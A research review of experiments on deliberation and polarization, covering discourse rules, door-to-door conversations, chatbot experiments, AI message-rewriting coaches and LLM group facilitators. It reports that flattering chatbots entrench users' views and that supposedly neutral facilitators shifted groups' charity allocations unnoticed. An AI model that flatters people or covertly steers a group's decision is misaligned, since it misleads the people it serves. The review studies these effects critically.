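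On one question, opponents of Swedish who talked without rules became more doubtful that having two languages benefits the economy, while those who talked with rules became less doubtful. On another, supporters who talked with rules became more willing to make Swedish lessons voluntary, which was the other side's main demand.

The effect is small, a difference of 0.47 points between the two conditions on a 14-point scale. The researchers used one-sided tests with a 10% significance threshold, which is lenient. The combined result would probably survive a stricter test, but the separate results for each side might not. The tests also treated participants as independent, although one talkative member can sway a whole group. Still, the two conditions are comparable, and this experiment is the best evidence here that structure can stop a like-minded group from becoming more extreme.

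The evidence from the Finnish groups is weaker for the rules themselves, because every group that had the rules also had someone enforcing them. Lindell and colleagues say they treat the two as a package and don't try to separate them. The 2019 article's summary mentions only "deliberative norms", so a reader could easily think the researchers had tested a list of rules. Most of the benefit may have come from the moderator asking a group of opponents what a Swedish speaker would say. Equally, the rules may have worked as soon as people heard them. Unenforced civility reminders in political subreddits had no detectable effect, but those communities differed from the Finnish groups in too many ways to settle the question.

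### What people talk about

Other experiments have varied the content of a conversation between two people. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report field experiments with door-to-door campaigners. In the full version of a conversation about unauthorized immigrants, campaigners argued for more inclusive policies, asked voters about their own experiences, listened without judging and told stories in return. In a shorter version, they kept the arguments but left out the non-judgmental exchange of stories.

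The shorter version had no detectable effect. The full version made voters' attitudes less exclusionary for at least four months. The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, but few effects in this field last that long.

Kalla and Broockman removed both nonjudgmental listening, which is a discourse norm, and stories, which are content, at the same time. A voter might have softened because the campaigner didn't scold her, because she heard about a particular immigrant's life, or because she remembered being treated as an outsider herself. Only the campaigner had to follow the norm, and had practised doing so. The campaigners were also advocates rather than mediators, since they wanted voters to reach a particular conclusion.

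In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Cross-Partisan Conversations for Reducing Affective Polarization* (2022), Santoro and Broockman paired Democrats and Republicans who didn't know each other for video calls and varied the topic. Pairs who described their perfect day became much less hostile to the other party, though the effect did not last. Pairs who discussed points of disagreement, such as why each supported their own party, showed no such change. Avoiding politics might therefore help a facilitator who wants people to like each other, but it doesn't help a group that has to make a political decision, such as setting a speed limit.

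### When party and opinion don't match

The perfect-day conversations removed both politics and disagreement, so they can't show which of the two mattered. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) kept the politics and varied the disagreement. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about, wrote down their position and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them, a pairing that would be hard to arrange between people.

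The table compares three versions against a chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them. Affective polarization here is the participant's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 47.5 beforehand. The other two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk again |
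|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The two surprising chatbots worked in different ways. The chatbot playing an opponent who agreed made people warmer towards the other party by 4.27 points. The one playing a fellow partisan who disagreed mainly made people cooler towards their own party, which accounts for about three quarters of the fall in that row. If affective polarization means dislike of opponents, the second chatbot hardly reduced it. Someone who has come to like both parties less is less polarized by this measure, but not obviously easier to argue with.

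Participants also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, especially after talking to an opponent who agreed with them. Their own positions did not become more or less extreme. At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between conditions had disappeared, but people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw a larger gap between themselves and their party.

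Kim and colleagues think these conversations worked because they broke the expected link between party and opinion. The effect in the bottom row doesn't fit that theory well, since people expect an opponent to disagree. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suggest that it may partly reflect the chatbot's instructions to stay civil, so some people may have been surprised by the opponent's manners rather than its opinions. The experiment can't test this, because the chatbot was civil in every condition. It also had no group that skipped the conversation, so part of each difference could come from the agreeable fellow partisan making people more polarized.

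Participants wrote their longest and most responsive messages to an opponent who disagreed, and that condition scored highest on the researchers' index of discussion quality, but it was also the one participants were least willing to repeat. However, Grönlund (2021) found in *Disagreement and Deliberation* that participants in Finnish citizen deliberations were generally satisfied however much their group disagreed. Good moderation might explain the contrast, but so might the setting, since the Finnish participants talked with a group of people in a room and the others had four exchanges with a machine.

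### What each design can separate

An experiment can credit an effect to a feature only if some participants had the feature and otherwise similar participants didn't.

| Experiment | Rules | Facilitation | Content | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schkade and colleagues | None | None | Same issues | Like-minded |
| Grönlund and colleagues | Same for all | Same for all | Same briefing | **Varied** |
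| Lindell and colleagues | **Varied with facilitation** | **Varied with rules** | Same briefing | Like-minded |
| Kalla and Broockman | **Non-judgmental listening varied with stories** | None | **Stories varied with listening** | Campaigner and voter |
| Santoro and Broockman | Not varied | Not varied | **Topic varied** | Opponents |
| Kim and colleagues | Civil tone for all | None | **Agreement varied** | **Chatbot's party varied** |

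Company and content have each been tested alone in at least one experiment, and both clearly matter. None of these studies varied a stated rule alone. The two experiments that came closest changed it together with a moderator or with the stories people told. The deliberative polls didn't test a stated rule alone either. Matias varied only the announcement of rules in r/science, but he measured compliance and participation, not opinions or hostility.

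To separate the effect of rules from the effect of enforcement, researchers would need four kinds of group: rules with an active moderator, rules alone, a moderator who intervenes without announcing any rules, and neither. Lindell and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If rules alone had half that effect, researchers would need about four times as many people in each condition, or roughly 1,500 in total. That would be expensive with human moderators, but an AI facilitator would make it cheaper because researchers could switch the announcement and the enforcement on and off separately and keep everything else the same.

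## AI coaching for individual speakers

An AI coach can apply a norm to one person without announcing it to anyone else. For example, a program can offer the speaker a ready-to-send sentence that acknowledges what the other person said. If the speaker sends it, the other person reads the machine's words. The program can also question people privately before a discussion, so that they have already thought about the other side when they arrive but still choose their own words.

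### One message through the system

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of AI rewriting. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 Americans for online chats and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In randomly chosen pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

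Suppose Marta tells Dale that a background check would have stopped the man who shot her cousin. Dale types, "Criminals don't fill in forms. Checks just annoy people like me." The program holds his message and shows him three alternatives in random order, which might look like this:

- **Restating:** "You think a check would have stopped the man who shot your cousin. I doubt it, because criminals don't fill in forms. Checks just annoy people like me."
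- **Validating:** "I can see you care a lot about this issue. I just think criminals don't fill in forms, and checks annoy people like me."
- **More polite:** "I'm not sure checks would help much, since criminals tend not to fill in forms. They can be frustrating for owners like me."

Dale can send one of these, edit it, or send what he first wrote, and Marta sees only the message he sends. The program does not intervene on his next turn but does on the one after that, whatever his tone.

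Users accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two thirds. The paper also reports 899 replaced messages, half of 1,798, so the first two figures may count each suggestion twice, which would not change the acceptance rate. Of the accepted suggestions, 40% were polite versions, 30% were restatements, and 30% were validations.

### The partner gained more than the user

When people received at least one suggestion, their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. These partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect political opponents and let them make their case. The reciprocity gain was about 6 points in chats that ran to full length.

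The coached users did not rate the conversation more highly, which is unsurprising, since nobody was coaching their partners to acknowledge them. But their democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did. Neither group changed its views on gun policy more than people in the control chats did.

The chats were supposed to continue until the user had received four suggestions, but only 698 people (44%) were in chats that lasted that long. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in equally long control chats. The comparison is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. If impatient users found the suggestions irritating and left, for example, the long assisted chats would contain unusually patient people. The researchers' checks supported this assumption, but the 6-point figure still depends on it. They contacted participants again nearly three months later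 and found no lasting effects.

As with any coached paraphrase, Marta's rating can't show that Dale understood her. The change in Dale's attitude is more interesting because it suggests that sending an acknowledgement may make the sender more tolerant, even when a machine drafted it.

### Suggesting words compared with giving instructions

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) compared two kinds of AI suggestions in a study of 711 people. Participants discussed a controversial topic in small groups for four three-minute rounds and could move between chat rooms. Some received suggestions based only on their own position, while others received suggestions that also considered the views of the rest of their group.

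Suggestions that included other people's perspectives made the conversations more positive, and participants became less sorted into like-minded rooms. Suggestions based only on the user's position left the sorting largely unchanged. The researchers detected no effect on sorting when they instead told people directly to use the same perspective-taking strategy.

Few studies compare stating a norm with helping people follow it, and the results of this one favour helping. This is consistent with the weak effects of civility reminders on Reddit. But Huq and colleagues tested the instruction in a separate, later experiment, and failing to detect an effect does not show that instructions work less well than AI help. The AI changed the discussions even though many participants used few or none of its suggestions.

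### Questioning people before they talk

The case for private questioning comes partly from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued that much deliberation happens inside people's heads as they weigh considerations and imagine other points of view. But the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, so people who reason alone mostly collect support for what they already believe. A chatbot might raise some of the objections they would otherwise hear from other people.

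Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, reflecting in writing without help, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI, with two people who had done the same activity.

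The chatbot and the written exercise asked people to do the same things: explain their view and their main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. The chatbot's instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time. It could raise a competing consideration, but not a string of objections that might make people defensive. The instructions also barred it from praising or criticising anyone's position, or trying to make anyone less extreme.

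One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. When asked how it would work in practice, the participant admitted to having only "abstract arguments". The chatbot later asked how the principle applied if people need to be healthy in order to work, and the participant called the problem "somewhat circular". In the group discussion, the participant said the policy might unfairly hurt people who were too ill to work, and their support fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale.

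An opponent of facial recognition stayed at 1, the lowest level of support, throughout but still told the group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate how the method can work, so the cases don't show how often it does.

### Better discussions, mainly where people disagreed

The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

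| Comparison | All groups (391) | Groups with opposing views (303) | Groups without (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vs video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot vs written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection vs video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.31 is modest, meaning that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit seems to depend on the group having opposing views, which makes sense if the chatbot prepares people to answer objections, but the estimate for groups without opposing views is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

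The advantage over written reflection is also less certain than the advantage over the video. The main analysis gives every message equal weight, so talkative members count for more. When the researchers gave every member equal weight, the advantage over written reflection fell to 0.23 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores for habits people picked up from talking to it. A second Google model's scores for the groups correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. Human ratings of 108 messages correlated with Gemma's total scores at 0.70, but hardly at all with its scores for respect towards groups. The overall result is therefore more reliable than any claim about which quality improved.

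Written reflection left people with more extreme positions than the video did, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict, and less confident that they understood the policy. About 42% of people who reflected in writing admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot, but people who admitted this did not have better discussions afterward.

Just before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in either other condition. After the discussion, most of these differences had disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot helped people start learning earlier what the others learned by talking to each other. The timing of opinion change fits this explanation. Chatbot users changed their positions more during the seven minutes of reflection and less during the discussion than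 the others did, but the total change was about the same in every condition.

### Socratic questions and extreme positions

José Ramón Enríquez (2025) of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab studied a Socratic chatbot that asked people to explain the arguments for their own position. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one, on a gun regulation linked to mental health, talking to the chatbot moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, or an AI that corrected their grammar. In the other, on abortion, handguns and voter ID, people with extreme views moderated them more after talking to the Socratic chatbot than after grammar correction. They also gave more money across party lines and were less likely to endorse extreme comments.

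*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which reviews the study, reports that the chatbot introduced no outside information. In the transcripts, moderation was associated with greater attention to other perspectives, and finding better arguments did not explain it. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Enríquez could randomly assign the chatbot but could not control how much attention people paid to their opponents. People who were already moderating their views might have mentioned the other side more often as a result.

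After a month, only some of the effects remained. People showed little sign of having become more moderate on issues they had not discussed with the chatbot. The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties had initially agreed most, and among people who had been less sure of their views.

Asking people to justify their views can also polarize them. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which participants became slightly more polarized on immigration and tariffs after explaining their answers to an AI interviewer. This may be because asking for reasons helps only if it leads people to think about someone who would reject those reasons.

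The coach's manner also matters. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) reports research showing that flattering chatbots can make users more certain they are right and less willing to consider other people's perspectives. Li and colleagues warn that their results apply to a chatbot they designed to be neutral, not to the commercial chatbots people ordinarily use.

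The two questioning studies also judge success differently. Moderation may be a good outcome for someone who has ignored strong objections, but a person with an extreme view may be right. Li and colleagues told their chatbot not to make anyone less extreme, and they scored the discussion instead of the change in opinion.

### Sway in the classroom

Sway combines coaching with live facilitation. Philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella developed it for students. It pairs students who disagree about a topic their instructor has chosen. While they chat by text, an AI called Guide asks both questions and points out assumptions. If a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a more respectful way to make the same point. Heterodox Academy, which helped develop the platform, reports in its overview *Sway* (2026) that more than 11,000 students have used it.

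In over 10,000 comparisons of students' opinions before and after a chat, 56% of those who began with an extreme view ended up with a more moderate one, and the share holding extreme views fell by 23%. If both figures use the same definition of "extreme" and the 23% is a relative fall, then for every 100 students who began with an extreme view, 77 held one afterward. Only 44 of those were from the original 100, so about 33 others must have moved from a moderate view to an extreme one.

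As with the extreme partisans in Dallas, some of this movement would have happened without a conversation, and it is hard to know how much without a control group. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that students' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale, but this finding has the same problem because Sway picks partners whose answers are far apart.

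The results are even weaker evidence about rewriting. Sway flagged fewer than 0.4% of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, so most students probably never saw a suggested rewording. Any benefit is much more likely to come from Guide's questions, or just from a private conversation with a classmate who disagrees.

*Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (Carlson, 2026) describes an early pilot in which 120 people talked for 30 minutes with someone who held opposing views. Afterwards, they reported being more open to those views and better able to understand someone they disagreed with.

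### Does polite wording misrepresent the speaker?

Marta may take Dale's courtesy as evidence of how he feels. If he writes that he can see how much she cares, she may conclude that her story moved him and that he might listen to her next point. If he clicked on that suggested sentence because it was the quickest way to continue, his message has misled her.

Argyle and colleagues reply that users stayed in control, since they could edit any suggestion or send their original message. Users left about a third of the suggestions unused. Few people would call it deceit to borrow polite phrases from an etiquette book or ask a friend to check an angry email.

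Control over the final text doesn't fully answer the objection, because rewriting can change how strongly a message expresses a view. "I'm not sure checks would help much" is on the same topic as "Criminals don't fill in forms", but it makes Dale sound less certain than he is. The researchers found that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals but contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement. To test for misrepresentation, researchers could ask partners to estimate how firmly the user held the position, then compare the estimate with the user's own answer.

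Carlson warns that an AI coach may also penalize students whose cultures express disagreement differently if it treats too narrow a range of language as constructive. If many people use the same coach, their wording may become more alike. Private questioning largely avoids these problems because participants write the whole discussion themselves, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Would it matter if partners knew?

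In the gun experiment, only the person using the assistant saw a tutorial about the tool, so partners probably thought the user had written the rephrased messages alone. Huq and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a message less favourably when they believe AI helped write it. If Marta had known about GPT-3, she might have felt less understood, and some of the 4-point gain might have disappeared.

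AI assistance can still work when people know about it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot could successfully introduce new arguments even when it was openly labelled as AI. But an acknowledgement, unlike an argument, is worth much less if the speaker doesn't mean it, so the experiment by Huq and colleagues is a closer comparison. Participants who received suggestions had good reason to suspect that others were getting them too, and their conversations still became more positive.

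Telling a random half of partners about the assistant would show how much of its benefit depends on their not knowing. Whatever the result, there is a good case for telling all partners, because a tool meant to build trust between opponents could do a lot of damage if they later found out that an AI had written the kindest remarks in their conversation.

### What people keep when the tool is gone

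People who rely on a coach may never learn to do without it. Carlson cites an experiment in which students who used ordinary GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor did worse in later exams, while students whose AI tutor had safeguards for learning did not. Similarly, someone whose coach always acknowledges the other person's view for them may come to think of themselves as a good listener, but not know how to respond without the coach, for example when a relative brings up gun control at dinner.

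There is little evidence on whether the benefits of coaching last. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that they can last ten minutes after people stop using the chatbot, in discussions of the same policy. Enríquez found that moderation hardly spread to other issues, which suggests that people had reconsidered one question without acquiring a general habit. The effects that Argyle and colleagues found disappeared after three months, but this is less informative because their follow-up tested for lasting changes in attitude rather than skill.

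Repeated practice might do more. At the University of California, Los Angeles, the sociologist Abigail Saguy ran six Sway conversations in one course, and her students told her that they got better at disagreeing. Their reports don't prove that they improved, and any improvement may be only partly due to Sway, because the students also did in-person interviews and reflection exercises.

The gun experiment would allow a more direct test, because the program rewrote only every other turn. If Dale was learning, then as the chat went on, the messages he wrote without help should have contained more acknowledgement than those of people in the control group.

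## AI facilitators in live group discussion

The Stanford platform's automated moderator mostly manages speaking turns. Newer AI facilitators use a language model to read the discussion and respond within seconds, usually with a message to the whole group. Their designers write discourse norms into the model's instructions, so a group may have to follow rules its members haven't been shown.

### Deciding whether to speak

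*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Every ten seconds, a program checks a three-person chat for new messages. If there are any, a language model reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment: summarizing the discussion, nudging someone who has said little, or playing devil's advocate against the choice the group is settling on. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes the message. The program then checks the chat again, and if anyone has posted since, it discards the draft and starts over. People in these chats typically replied within about 14 seconds, so without this second check the facilitator would often respond to a point the group was no longer discussing.

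The instructions list signs that should raise or lower each score. A nudge should score higher when someone hasn't written in the last eight to ten messages, and devil's advocacy when all three people agree quickly without considering alternatives. Each move should score lower if the facilitator has just made it.

Suppose Priya and Tom, from the argument about the market square, agree within a minute to close it on alternate Saturdays, while Lena writes nothing. If the model scores devil's advocacy highest, it will post an argument for another option. If it scores a nudge highest, it will prompt Lena for her opinion, and her worry about parking is much more likely to come up.

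### Three sets of instructions

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of instructing a facilitator. One was a general prompt that told the model only to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact answer. Another was a summarizing prompt that told it to recap people's views, point out shared themes and disagreements, and suggest next steps.

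The most detailed prompt listed six ways a discussion can fail, with a response to each. If a group agrees without giving reasons, for example, the model should ask for a reason or check that everyone really agrees. If people explain their own views without answering one another, it should ask someone to respond to another person's point. The other problems are low effort, drifting off topic, one or two people dominating, and getting stuck between two options.

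The table gives averages for five-minute discussions among three people, all using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Prompt | Facilitator's messages | Facilitator's words | Words from all three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.1 | 539 | 116 |
| Summarizing | 4.3 | 186 | 128 |
| Failures and responses | 3.9 | 120 | 132 |

With the general prompt, the facilitator wrote more than four times as much as the whole group. All three prompts told it to speak rarely, but only the two detailed ones also limited each message to three sentences. The general prompt was used in a separate study with different participants, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Telling a model to speak rarely was evidently not enough to limit how much it wrote, at least for the small, fast models of 2025.

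When the model used the list of failures, it found no problem in 43% of its checks. It most often reported agreement that came too early or without reasons (636 times). These are the model's own diagnoses, so they don't show how often groups really agreed too early.

### Dividing $7,200 between charities

Parisi and colleagues had groups of three discuss how to divide real money among charities. The study had 846 participants, who filled 879 places because a few took part twice. Each group had three rounds and considered three of nine charities in each. Everyone privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed the choice for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The more closely a group's members agreed, the more influence the group had on how the researchers shared out $7,200.

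The first study, with 204 participants, compared three models using the general prompt. The second, with 675, compared the two detailed prompts against having no facilitator, and every group tried all three conditions in random order. The researchers scored consensus from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three people chose exactly the same split.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarizing | Failures and responses |
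|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the group | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus or made participation more equal. But the task left little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. People with nothing personal at stake can easily compromise between an ocean charity and an orphanage, so the result is only weak evidence about groups with a serious conflict.

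### Steering a group without making suggestions

The facilitators didn't change how much people agreed, but they changed what some groups agreed on. With the list of failures, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the money than they did without a facilitator, and with the summarizing prompt they gave it 3.8 points less. The difference went to other charities.

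Both prompts described the facilitator as neutral and barred it from introducing its own ideas. Parisi and colleagues think it influenced groups by repeating what people had said. In one discussion from the first study, someone proposed giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another person had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans' charity, but was happy to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, and the first person then offered to move to 50–50. The facilitator formally proposed that split to the group, and everyone accepted.

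The facilitator also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans, and the whole group already preferred animals, so it may have made no difference. More generally, repetition should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others. It can explain a consistent fall in a charity's share only if the facilitator mostly repeated low figures for that charity, either because people mostly proposed low figures or because the model selected them.

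The researchers had not predicted the shift and call this part of the analysis exploratory. The result is strong enough that it is unlikely to have arisen by chance from testing nine charities with two prompts. It shows that the facilitators influenced the decision, but not that they made it worse, because there is no correct share for the Global Fund for Women. Participants could not have noticed this influence, because each group saw only its own discussion.

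### Feeling included

Participants in the second study significantly preferred having a facilitator to having none. When they explained why, 90 people who preferred the summarizing facilitator and 106 who preferred the other one mentioned inclusion. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this impression an "illusion of inclusion", since neither facilitator made participation more equal.

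In the survey straight after each round, however, people said they felt heard about equally with and without a facilitator. The sense of greater inclusion therefore comes from the reasons people gave for a preference, not from everyone's ratings.

As in the deliberative polls, equal participation is not the same as equal influence. If the facilitator repeats a quiet person's one good point, that point may carry more weight even though the person writes nothing more.

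### A task with a hidden answer

Córdova and colleagues tested their facilitator on a different kind of problem, a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Three people had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one rated "exceptional" on the most attributes. Everyone saw four attributes, and each person saw two more that the others couldn't.

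| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen only by person 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen only by person 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seen only by person 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | **4** | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, person 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A and favours A. Person 2 favours B and person 3 favours C, also because of three exceptional ratings each. If person 1 reveals the two exceptional ratings for A that the others haven't seen, person 3 can see that A leads C by four to three. Person 2 still sees A and B tied at three each, and needs to hear from person 3 as well.

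The researchers randomly assigned 138 groups to have no facilitator, a facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or one that wrote to each member privately. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose candidate A. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The model had only the candidate ratings that people mentioned, so it could not simply steer groups to the right answer.

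Better sharing of information explains only part of the improvement. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3 private facts about A on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they did just as well as groups with a shared facilitator. Among groups where at most one member had learned enough to favour A, 25 of the 56 with a facilitator still chose A unanimously, compared with 6 of the 28 without one.

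Some of the gain may come from agreement itself, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose A, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If groups chose at random, a third would be correct if they all reached agreement, but only a sixth if half of them did.

The facilitator also had help it wouldn't have in most meetings. The version for the whole group was told which person held information about teaching, funding and so on. It was also instructed to list each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is almost the same as working out the answer once people have shared those ratings.

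*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier and larger experiment that found no such improvement. The 1,475 participants, in 281 groups, had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI got the least engaged members to contribute more, and groups shared more information. But neither human nor AI facilitation significantly changed the groups' decisions.

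Córdova and colleagues might have got a better result because of the summaries and devil's advocacy, but their task was also easier. One member of each group favoured the right candidate from the start, whereas in harder versions of the task everyone starts with the same wrong favourite. Their estimate is also imprecise. The odds of success with a facilitator could be anywhere from slightly higher than without one to six times as high.

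### When there is no right answer

The hiring groups had a rule for choosing the winner and lacked only information, while everyone in the charity groups had the same information but no rule for weighing helping orphans against protecting rainforests. A facilitator that draws out facts can help when someone is missing one, but people who know the same facts may still want different outcomes. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help in such cases.

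Most political disputes involve both unshared facts and conflicting values. If only Lena knows that someone locks the bays behind the church on Saturdays, a nudge could prompt her to say so, and the group wouldn't rely on them for disabled drivers. But more facts won't settle how much inconvenience is acceptable for cleaner air. A summary of an argument about values is also harder to check than a count of a candidate's exceptional ratings, because the summarizer has to decide which values to mention.

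Summarizing a group's common ground could even make a like-minded group more extreme. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, a Dutch study of climate policy, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI facilitator that looked for common ground with one that used a national survey to present people and arguments missing from the discussion. More participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned with the common-ground facilitator than with the other. Sunstein's explanation of group polarization would predict this, since a summary of what a group has said adds no arguments from the other side. But the study had only 16 participants, all students on one course, so the difference may not replicate.

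### Adding what nobody has said

ArgumentBot, the openly labelled bot that introduces new arguments, provides much better evidence about missing perspectives. Its designers asked 66 European experts from politics, universities and civil society about using AI in healthcare, and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five people then discussed the question for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with the list and chose a missing argument at random. The bot then asked whether the group had considered that argument and added a sentence of explanation.

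*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups without the bot mentioned an average of 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. When the bot appeared as "Alex (Moderator)", the averages were 16.2 and 17.4. The second experiment also tested the label "Alex (AI Moderator)", and those groups averaged 16.6. The estimated effect was smaller with the AI label, but the difference between the two labels was not significant. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, its effect was significant only in the first experiment.

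The bot made three suggestions, and groups discussed one or two more arguments than they otherwise would have. The extra arguments may have just been responses to those suggestions. That would still be useful, because it would mean people didn't ignore the bot, but it wouldn't show that the bot helped them think of arguments themselves.

The bot had no effect on how equally people participated. In the second experiment, participants felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and most versions of the bot made the discussion feel less representative. The designers had expected the opposite. Perhaps hearing what they had missed made people notice how narrow their discussion was, or perhaps the bot simply disrupted it.

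### A facilitator that learned to say less

Designers usually write facilitators' instructions by hand. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had language models write them instead, using 432 conversations with facilitators that had expert-written prompts. One model drew lessons from the transcripts, survey answers and results, and another turned the lessons into rules. An AI judge then compared what a facilitator would do under the new rules and the old ones. The first version of the judge agreed poorly with human annotators, and its judgments led to a rule to intervene at regular intervals, which no annotator had endorsed. The researchers revised the judge until it agreed with the human majority on 80% of test cases.

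The process produced 53 readable rules. Many tell the facilitator when to stay quiet, such as during a fast exchange or for 60 to 90 seconds after a controversial claim. Others tell it to ask one question at a time and not to reopen an agreement that people reached freely and enthusiastically.

The researchers tested the rules with 154 new groups of three, who discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity. The trained facilitator spoke 24.7% less often and used 29% fewer words than the facilitator with expert-written prompts. Reports of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and people felt about equally heard.

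Task performance did not differ significantly, but that doesn't show it was equally good. In the negotiation, the share of agreements that added up correctly fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. Agreements that left some of the money unassigned rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138, possibly because the quieter facilitator missed arithmetic errors that a more active one would have caught. The study also compared two sets of people recruited at different times. Neither set included groups without a facilitator, so the study can't show whether having none would have worked even better.

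### Which instructions have made a difference

The best evidence for a single instruction comes from ArgumentBot, which only added missing arguments and was compared with having no bot. Limiting message length seems to make the facilitator talk less, but doesn't necessarily improve the discussion. Telling a facilitator to be neutral did not prevent it from influencing how groups divided money.

Results for inviting quiet members are mixed. Alsobay found that the least engaged people contributed more. When the facilitator with the list of failures detected uneven participation, it nearly always invited a quieter member, but participation didn't become more equal. Nudges didn't make participation more equal in the hiring task either. The combination of summaries, nudges and devil's advocacy improved decisions in that task, but every facilitated group could receive all three, so it isn't clear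 which of them helped.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Participants can judge whether a facilitator seemed busy and polite, but they can't judge its effects just by taking part, because they don't see how the same discussion would have gone without it. In the charity study, participants rated Claude 4.5 Haiku at 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion productive, and rated Gemini and GPT-5 mini above 4. Haiku wrote less than half as much as the others. Its groups had the largest average rise in consensus, although the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

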